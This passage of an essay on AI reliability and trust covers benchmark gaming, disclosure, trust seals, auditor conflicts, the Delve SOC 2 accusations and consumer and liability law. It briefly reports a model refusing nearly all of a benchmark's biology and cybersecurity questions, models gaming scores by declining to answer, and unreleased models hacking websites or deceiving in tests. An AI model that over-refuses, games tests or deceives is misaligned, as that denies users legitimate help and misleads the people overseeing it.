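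The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. Guo and colleagues' main estimate assumes the ideal decision-maker could learn from each case in the data which answer was right. This sets the benchmark too high and can make people look worse at telling good advice from bad. They report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it does not cover people who combine the two.

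### A two-way test of what users reward

Reliance measures show whether people use advice well, but a company also needs to know what makes people choose a product. It can find out by running an experiment that varies accuracy and presentation separately.

Researchers could start with 50 questions whose answers experts have agreed on. They would prepare one set of answers with 44 right and another with 48 right, each in a plain and a polished version. Experts would confirm that the two versions of each set made the same claims. Each participant would use one of the four resulting assistants, chosen at random, for all 50 questions. Afterwards, participants would decide whether to spend part of their payment to keep it.

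The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of people who keep the assistant:

| Accuracy | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| 44 of 50 right | 40% | 52% |
| 48 of 50 right | 46% | 58% |

Polished wording adds 12 points at either level of accuracy, and four more right answers add 6 points with either wording. At that rate, polish attracts as many customers as eight more right answers would. The less accurate assistant makes only six mistakes, so its maker could not match the effect of polish even by correcting all of them.

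The company would also compare costs. If the polish cost half as much as correcting four answers, each pound spent on polish would bring in four times as many customers as a pound spent on corrections.

The effects of accuracy and polish may interact. If accuracy mattered less in the polished column than in the plain one, polish might be making mistakes harder to notice. Counting the right and wrong answers people accepted would help test this.

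A second version of the experiment should tell participants the correct answer after each question. If accuracy then has a much larger effect on their choices, people care about it but cannot normally see it. Publishing error rates might then change what they buy. If accuracy still has little effect, better information alone is unlikely to help.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, this study would need about 2,200 people per version. With fewer people, researchers might detect the effect of polish, miss the effect of accuracy and wrongly conclude that users don't care about mistakes.

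### How a good test can still mislead

Companies have a reason to train for any test that affects their sales, and a model can improve on the test without improving elsewhere. To detect this, evaluators can keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private sets. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, has a private set for this purpose.

Stating the penalty in each question creates a similar opportunity, because a company could train its model to be cautious only on questions that include one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, so a test should also include questions without scoring instructions.

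A model can also avoid a low score by declining to answer too often. In November 2025, a program that answered "I don't know" to every AA-Omniscience question would have scored zero, which was as good as or better than 36 of the 40 models tested. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is even easier to lower this way. In one set of its results, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined almost every question it couldn't answer. Publishing the share of questions each model answers, along with the share of those answers that are right, would show which models decline too often.

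Some models refuse questions for reasons other than uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions because of its safety rules, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A buyer who needs help with biology would want the second set. Neither set shows whether Fable 5 can predict when it is likely to be wrong.

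Finally, a test may not resemble how people use the product. Short factual questions have one right answer, but the landlady's question may leave out an important fact about her tenancy, and a good assistant would ask for it. She may also argue with the reply, and models that look equally accurate on ordinary questions can differ greatly in how easily a user talks them out of a right answer. The best test would use a random sample of customers' actual questions and have experts grade the answers. But only the company has a full record of those questions, and many contain private details, so an outside evaluator would need its cooperation to draw a fair sample.

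## Disclosure, certificates and trust seals

A company whose assistant does well on a fair test has good reason to publish the result. In the classic argument from Grossman and from Milgrom, its rivals then publish theirs too, until only the worst company stays silent, so buyers can treat silence as a warning. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

### How unraveling should work

Suppose five companies sell assistants that would be worth £60, £70, £80, £90 and £100 a year to customers who knew how reliable each one was. Customers can't tell them apart, so they pay the average value, £80, for any of them. The best company can then earn £20 more per customer by proving its quality. The other four products are worth £75 on average, so the second-best company gains £15 by proving its quality too. The remaining three average £70, so the £80 company does the same, and then the £70 company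 does. Customers now know that the only company that hasn't proved its quality is the worst.

The argument assumes that proof costs nothing and that customers think less of a company that offers none. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, review evidence from older markets, where often only some companies disclose. Makers of healthier food tended to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy food often did not. Compulsory labels then changed what people bought, so evidently many shoppers had not inferred that unlabelled food was likely to be less healthy.

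### Why it stalls for AI

If proof costs £12 per customer in the example, the two best companies still publish it, because they gain £20 and £15 per customer before that cost. The company whose product is worth £80 would gain only £10, so it doesn't publish. Customers pay £70 for each of the three products without published proof and can't tell the £80 one from the £60 one.

Proving that an AI product is reliable can be expensive. If experts charged £20 to grade each answer, the 1,100 questions needed to tell 96% accuracy from 98% would cost £22,000 per product, and the company would have to repeat the test for every major update. Each test would cost about 2p per customer for a company with a million customers and £22 for one with a thousand. A small company that publishes no evidence of reliability may therefore just be unable to afford the test.

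Companies can also choose which test results to publish. If there were one agreed test of legal assistants, customers would notice a missing score. But there are hundreds of AI benchmarks, so almost any company can publish a good result on at least one, and customers would have to know which results were missing. Erlei and colleagues add that sellers can delay or bury bad news, or make their products harder to compare.

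Publishing a product's flaws can also hurt a company directly. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out that a company that documents its system's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to its weaknesses. Suppose the curt assistant's maker reports that the assistant gets 4 in 100 tenancy questions wrong, mostly about notice periods. A landlord who lost a case over a notice period could use the report as evidence that the company knew of the problem, and a rival could quote it in an advertisement. The fluent assistant is wrong three times as often, but if its maker never ran the test, there is no such report to use against it.

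Customers may keep buying from a company that does not disclose test results for its products. Thomson Reuters did not take part in the Vals AI comparison of legal research products, and revenue in its legal division kept growing.

### An experimental market with lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested how much disclosure helps buyers when some AI systems are low-quality. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions: ten about whether an image showed skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. People could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Either way, they then learned whether the answer was right and earned 30 coins if it was.

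Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the version of the experiment. The researchers replaced all ten after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

Each system had one rating for accuracy in tests and another for the quality of its training data. Good systems rated high on both. All the lemons had poor data, but a third of them had a high accuracy rating, like a product that does well on a benchmark and badly in use. With no disclosure, people saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw the accuracy ratings. With full disclosure, they saw both ratings and could identify the good systems with certainty.

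A short calculation shows why even a partial label can be valuable. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people deciding alone would be right 55% of the time, which earns 16.5 coins per decision on average. A good system earns 27 coins and a lemon 4.5. When six of the ten systems are lemons, a system chosen at random has a 40% chance of being good. Delegating to it changes a person's expected earnings by

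0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins

Now suppose the person picks a system with a high accuracy rating. All the good systems have one, and so do a third of the lemons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the system is good:

(0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.67

Six systems have the high rating, and four of them are good. The expected change in earnings from delegating is now 0.67 × 27 + 0.33 × 4.5 − 16.5, or +3 coins. The label therefore changes what people should do, from making the decision themselves to delegating it.

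The table gives the same calculation for all three markets and shows how much the labels raised people's actual earnings over ten decisions. For the markets with three and nine lemons, the expected gains printed in the paper differ slightly from those its formula gives, but the difference never changes whether delegating is profitable.

| Lemons among the ten | Chance of a good system, without and with a high rating | Expected gain from delegating, without and with a high rating | Actual rise in earnings from labels, per ten decisions |
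|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70%, 88% | +3.8, +7.7 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 40%, 67% | −3.0, +3.0 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 10%, 25% | −9.8, −6.4 | 8.0 (not significant) |

A gain of 36.4 coins is a little more than one extra right answer in ten. The labels produced this gain by leading people to choose better systems, while people delegated as much as before.

People were much worse at deciding whether to delegate at all. Across the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups combined, they delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. To earn the most, a typical person should have delegated everything with three lemons and nothing with nine. Feedback after every decision did little to correct this. People overestimated the number of lemons when there were three, underestimated it when there were six or nine, and barely improved with practice.

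Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions in the market with nine lemons, the only one in which Erlei and colleagues tried it. People still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could see which system was 90% accurate. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 decisions, about 18% of what they would have earned by always delegating. They may have overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control or suspected a catch. The experiment can't show which, and only 30 people took part in this version. But the result suggests that people can still rely too little on a product after its seller has proved that it is good, which weakens the seller's reason to pay for the proof.

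Labels would probably help less in a real market than they did in the experiment. The lemons gave such bad advice that doing the opposite would have been right 85% of the time. Real products differ less in quality, so buyers would gain less from choosing the better one.

The sellers in the experiment also never reacted to the labels, whereas a real company would train its product to earn one. In the market with six lemons, two of the lemons have a high accuracy rating. If two more lemons earned that rating, a highly rated system would have a 50% chance of being good, and delegating to it would lose 0.75 coins on average. Like the degrees in Spence's example, a label is useful only if it is much harder for bad products to earn than for good ones.

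### Warnings that apply to every answer

The cheapest form of disclosure is a standing disclaimer, such as the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers in Germany tested a disclaimer on 508 adults. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation about it with a fictional chatbot. Half first saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be flawed.

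The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half the participants failed a question about what they had learned about the chatbot's sources. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention can't fully explain it.

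The information in the conversation was correct and the stakes were low, so people had little reason to become suspicious. The researchers also measured impressions, not whether anyone checked the facts. But the result is consistent with Liao and Sundar's finding that a warning icon made no difference.

A disclaimer on every answer, like a confidence score that never varies, can't help the landlady decide which answers to take to a solicitor. It also can't help her choose between two assistants that both carry it. Such disclaimers give users almost no information about reliability, though companies may still want them for legal reasons.

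Endorsements may affect trust more than warnings do. In a second experiment with 1,059 people, the same researchers attributed the sunscreen advice to either the chatbot or a human scientist. The scientist scored 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. If an expert's name raises trust more easily than a warning lowers it, companies have a reason to seek expert endorsements.

### A proposal for independent certificates

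A certificate could fix several of the problems with voluntary disclosure. Companies could not choose a flattering test, and the landlady would need to look for only one mark. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose such a scheme in a paper that the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026. One of them belongs to the Council, which could gain influence or income if certification spread. They do not say whether the Council would sell certificates itself.

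Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that companies underinvest in trustworthy products because they can't prove to buyers or investors that these products are more trustworthy. In a survey they cite of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

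Under the proposal, outside assessors would examine the product as people use it, including its interface and how the company handles incidents, and would continue after release. Certificates would come in tiers, as in LEED, a rating system for green buildings that has four levels. For the lowest tier, companies could submit evidence that many already have, such as safety tests and incident records. For the higher tiers, they would have to show that the product benefits the people it affects.

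This last requirement is ambitious. To show that an assistant benefits landladies, an assessor might compare the number of disputes among its users with the number among similar people who don't use it. That would take much longer than marking answers against a key. Tiers can also hide the information a buyer most wants. LEED lets a building offset a weakness in one area with strengths in others. If an AI scheme did the same, an assistant with excellent privacy controls could outrank one that made fewer mistakes, so a landlady would still need to see the error rate.

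Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that certificates may change little if buyers keep choosing on price, convenience or brand, so they want purchasing departments, insurers and investors to take certificates into account. They also insist that certifiers must have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, but they don't settle who would choose or pay the certifiers, which research on older certification schemes suggests matters a great deal.

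### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals meant to reassure visitors, and TRUSTe was the best-known issuer. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's automated system gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated computers and scanned them for spyware.

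| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy, certified | Untrustworthy, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

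The same rule applies here as in the market with lemons. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

This can happen even if the certifier turns some bad applicants away. A little-known site with something to hide may have more to gain from a seal than an honest one. If bad sites are twice as likely as good ones to apply, and every good applicant passes, rejecting half of the bad applicants only makes good and bad sites equally likely to hold the seal. The certifier has to reject more than half for the seal to be useful.

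TRUSTe did not vet sites strictly. It relied largely on sites' own accounts of what they did, and the sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its certified sites looked slightly safer than others, although the difference could be due to chance. But the process was slow, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

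TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also said its standards covered privacy and informed choice about personal data, whereas SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware. The two could disagree about a site without either being wrong, but most visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was generally safe.

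Edelman suggests that worthless trust seals survive because some users are slow to learn to ignore them or never do. A company can easily run an A/B test to find out whether a seal is profitable, and hundreds of companies renewed theirs every year. Edelman also cites a study of price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Seals therefore seem to have made money whether or not the seller deserved trust.

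Distrust of seals can also hurt honest companies. In an online experiment with 757 people, skepticism about web seals made participants more suspicious of the companies that displayed them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

TRUSTe depended on fees from the sites it judged, and the same conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where the law required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

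The existing rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But the factories still chose and paid their auditors, and some paid less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. For airborne particles, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

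For two years, the researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories:

- *Assignment:* the factory had to use an auditor picked for it at random.
- *Payment:* the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
- *Re-checking:* the engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- *Accuracy pay:* from the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

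Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution, especially those with the highest readings, which faced the harshest penalties.

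Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, the factories could keep picking lenient ones. Reported pollution had been falling but jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time.

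Auditors can be checked without repeating most of their work. Each audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year. If each factory had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team that audited 15 and invented all its readings would have a 96% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. A certifier of AI products could similarly have a second team redo a fifth of its assessments.

An AI scheme could copy the other changes by charging every applicant the same fee and letting a central body assign the assessors. Re-checkers would need access to the version of the product the first team tested, because companies update their models often. The regulator would be harder to copy, because Gujarat's factories had to submit to audits and faced fines or closure for bad results, whereas a company that fails a voluntary AI assessment can go without the certificate. Unless buyers insisted on certificates,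 the reform would make certificates more accurate but not necessarily make products more reliable.

### The certificates available now

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing tools for governing AI, including laws, guidelines, benchmarks and certificates. They rated each as strong, partial or none on several criteria. The table shows the ratings of three schemes on two of those criteria. The raters favor a new scheme, so their ratings may be harsh.

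| Scheme | What it covers | Attention to real-world impact | Signal to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI | None | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Outside assessment of AI systems | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | A consumer label developed by the Swiss Digital Initiative | Partial | Strong |

A company can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 by having the right procedures and controls. These may well improve its product, but the certificate does not show how often the product's answers are right. A landlady who sees "ISO certified" beside an assistant could easily and wrongly assume, as visitors did with the TRUSTe seal, that it covers what she cares about. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, none of the ten tools requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

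In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot program in which independent organizations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance objectives.

### The accusations against Delve

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite the security standard SOC 2 as evidence that voluntary certification can spread without a law. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's assessment of how securely a company handles its customers' data. Suppliers had to get one once large businesses began to demand it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues don't mention that SOC 2 was at the center of a scandal four months before their proposal.

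The scandal concerned Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining such reports quickly. In March 2026 a group of anonymous former customers, using the name DeepDelver (2026), published *Delve*, which accused the company of producing fake evidence and of writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed.

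Delve denied issuing fake reports. TechInformed reports that the company said it did not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issued every final report, and that customers could bring their own auditor or use one from its network. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits. By early April, Delve and the startup investor Y Combinator had parted ways. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Delve also said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network. One of its founders admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is not an admission that the reports were fabricated.

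AI companies were among those affected. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 security certification. TechInformed cites a report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work, and LiteLLM announced at the end of March that it would get certified again. Its customers could see the badges but could not easily judge the audits behind them. Even a flawless SOC 2 report would not show whether an AI model's answers are right, because it covers data security.

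If the accusations are true, the causes resemble those in Gujarat. The client pays the auditor, can choose which one to use, and wants a badge quickly to close a sale. Kelly (2026) also raised concerns about this market, warning company directors in *Boardroom* in June about audit mills that sell cheap, easy assurance.

American audit firms must let other accountants review their work. According to Lema, a vendor, a new firm's first review is ordinarily not due until 18 months after it enrolls in the review program. Until then, clients may mistake enrollment for proof of quality.

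The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has since issued guidance on the risks, as reported in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. CertPro, another vendor, says the guidance encourages reviewers to examine several SOC 2 reports from any firm that produces many, and to look at how the firm uses templates and automation. This should make copied reports easier to catch, because a reviewer who reads only one can't tell that hundreds of others contain the same sentences. It is still a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where the engineers remeasured the smoke from the same chimneys.

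## Consumer law and liability for AI errors

Unlike voluntary certification, the law applies to a company whether or not it chooses to take part. If the landlady loses a deposit dispute after following the fluent assistant's advice, a regulator could punish the company for overstating the assistant's reliability, or a court could make it pay for her loss. A company can avoid the regulator's penalty by claiming less, but the only reliable way to avoid paying for customers' losses is to reduce the assistant's mistakes.

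### Claims about reliability

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead.

Under a separate rule, which dates from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, a seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The seller therefore has to do the checking, which the landlady cannot afford to do herself. The evidence required depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do and on what experts in the field would expect. If the maker of the fluent assistant advertised "98% accurate on tenancy law" after testing it only on exam questions, it would break this rule even if the figure later proved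 correct.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly lets authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader has none. In the United Kingdom, the advertising code requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims before an advertisement appears. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine companies that mislead consumers up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

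American penalties are usually weaker. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power the agency had most often used to win refunds. This helps explain why Workado only had to stop making unsupported accuracy claims.

These rules work best against numerical claims such as Workado's 98%. A company can respond without improving its product, by replacing the figure with a word like "trustworthy", which courts tend to treat as mere sales talk. But the rules also help honest sellers. If false figures are risky to publish, buyers have more reason to believe the curt assistant's maker when it advertises 96% accuracy. In the model of a firm with two things to improve, that would raise v, the weight of the errors that users notice.

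### Tone and persona

Consumer law is harder to apply to a confident tone. But EU law covers practices whose overall presentation deceives people, even if every statement is correct, and the FTC judges advertisements by their net impression. A regulator could therefore argue that an assistant that never expresses doubt implies that it is reliable.

The authority would need evidence of what users take an assistant's confident tone to mean. The FTC sometimes relies on surveys that compare people who see an advertisement with a control group who see it without the disputed feature. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which people relied on plainly worded answers about as often as on confident ones, is close to such a survey. The authority would also have to decide how reliable an assistant must be before it may sound sure. Neither American nor European law sets a figure, and an assistant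 that is right 88% of the time on tenancy law may be right 99% of the time on other subjects.

Regulators have paid more attention to human-like personas. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and how their advertising and disclosures describe the risks. CoinGeek quotes the agency's concern that chatbots designed to talk "like a friend or confidant" may lead some users, especially children and teenagers, to trust them. The FTC issued the orders to collect information for a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

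A persona is easier to challenge when it amounts to a claim about competence. DoNotPay sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. California has gone further for medicine, where since January 2026 it has barred AI companies from using terms or phrases, in advertising or in the product itself, that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for legal advice, but an assistant could still sound like a lawyer without claiming to be one.

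### The FTC inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. A spokesperson confirmed that the demands concern possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety.

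On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). At that point, the FTC had not accused Anthropic of deception.

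The inquiry began after unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may never cover how often a chatbot gives wrong answers. Its request for marketing materials comes closest to that question. The FTC asked about accuracy more directly in an earlier investigation of OpenAI. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, the agency demanded every advertisement and public statement on the accuracy of OpenAI's products, and any research on what consumers understood about them. Such research could show whether a company knew that its users overestimated its product.

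### Making the seller pay

Liability changes the company's calculation even if it never makes a claim. Return to the firm that chose a reliability of 0.16 because noticed errors had a weight of only 0.2. Suppose it must now pay L for each unit by which r falls short of 1. A little more reliability earns mv in sales and saves L in payments, so the firm improves it until

r = (mv + L)/k

With m = 1, v = 0.2 and k = 1.25, a payment of L = 0.8 raises reliability to 0.8, the level the firm would choose if users could see every error. Cue quality stays at 0.64 because the payment does not depend on it. If cues and reliability compete for the same engineers, this payment makes the firm switch entirely from cues to reliability.

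The firm loses 0.144, because it takes in 0.672 but spends 0.656 on improvements and 0.16 on compensation. It would have to raise its prices or close. Customers might accept a higher price from a seller that compensates them. Alternatively, a court could make the firm pay compensation only if it fell short of a set standard. If the standard were 0.8, a firm that met it would pay no compensation and earn 0.016. The court would first have to decide what standard is reasonable.

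In practice, a firm pays for only part of the harm its errors do. For example, if users discover one harmful error in five, prove the cause in half of those cases, and then recover half of their loss, the firm pays for 5% of the harm.

| Share of harm the firm pays for | L | Reliability (r) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that courts should raise damages to make up for the cases in which the injurer escapes liability. Here that would mean awarding 20 times the loss. American courts normally award extra damages only for outrageous conduct, and most European courts do not award them.

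### Why the payments are small

The errors that customers overlook when choosing a product are often the ones that nobody sues over. Liability is therefore weakest for credence goods, where market pressure is also weak. Its one advantage over the market is that a single well-informed claimant can make a company pay. The landlady may also discover the mistake when she loses her dispute, long after she chose her subscription.

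The landlady would still have to prove that the advice caused her loss. Jake Moffatt proved this in a 2024 Canadian case, after Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. He kept a screenshot, the airline's website contradicted the chatbot, and the fare difference was easy to calculate. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The landlady's case would be harder because the assistant may have answered a badly worded question, and she may have been about to keep the deposit anyway.

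Contracts further reduce what AI companies pay for errors. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have limited its liability to $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. European and British law restrict such terms in consumer contracts, but a landlady asking about her rental business may not count as a consumer.

Disclaimers can also help a company defeat a claim. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and partly on evidence that the journalist who saw the statement had not believed it. If general warnings affect trust as little as the sunscreen experiment suggests, they can help a company in court while doing little to stop users from believing false statements.

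Insurers are withdrawing from some of these risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion gives a rich company more reason to be careful, because it must pay claims from its own funds. An uninsured startup with £2 million that faces £10 million of claims can pay only a fifth of them, so its customers are not fully compensated and it has less reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for.

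Some insurers have instead begun to cover AI errors. Since 2025 the startup Armilla has sold policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in initial tests. If insurers charge more to cover less accurate products, companies will have a reason to improve accuracy that does not depend on the landlady's judgment.

### Europe's new product liability rules

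The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive deals with several of the obstacles above. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot exclude its liability by contract.

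A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and its presentation affects what they are entitled to expect. A company that markets its assistant as a dependable medical adviser may therefore face a stricter standard than one that markets a writing aid. Trust cues can thus increase a company's liability, an effect the model did not include.

The landlady would still get nothing, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Even a patient injured by bad advice might lose their claim. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a painful reaction. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a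 defective product, and the new directive's preamble also distinguishes information from products.

American courts have drawn a similar line. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them as tools. An AI assistant's advice is information, like the guide's, but it comes from software that a company designed and tested. Judges have yet to settle which comparison applies.

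The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct, including for some losses that product liability rules don't cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states failed to agree.

### American proposals

The strongest liability clause now before Congress is in a discussion draft, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The clause fits an agent that breaks into another company's website much better than a chatbot that misinforms its own user. If a chatbot misinforms a landlady about her tenant, for example, she is the user and not a third party. The tenant is a third party, but giving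 her advice may not count as an action against him.

Two Democrats and one Republican are sponsoring the draft AI safety legislation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, they emphasize safety requirements, civil penalties and states' freedom to adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

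Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have drafted a general duty of care for AI companies, which could reach further than either House proposal. But their draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so its effect on users would depend on which state protections it displaced.

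### Duties on design

The EU's AI Act regulates some products before anything goes wrong. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three of these rules bear directly on the gap between perceived trustworthiness and reliability:

- *Accuracy:* the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and how the company measured it.
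- *Instructions for use:* they must also describe circumstances that could make the system less accurate and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people.
- *Human oversight:* the design must help the people supervising the system to stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and must let them override it.

The first two rules give business buyers figures that makers could otherwise withhold. The rule on groups of people might require the maker of a melanoma classifier like the one described by Schlicker and colleagues to report separate results for light and dark skin. But the act does not define an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are still working on the technical details.

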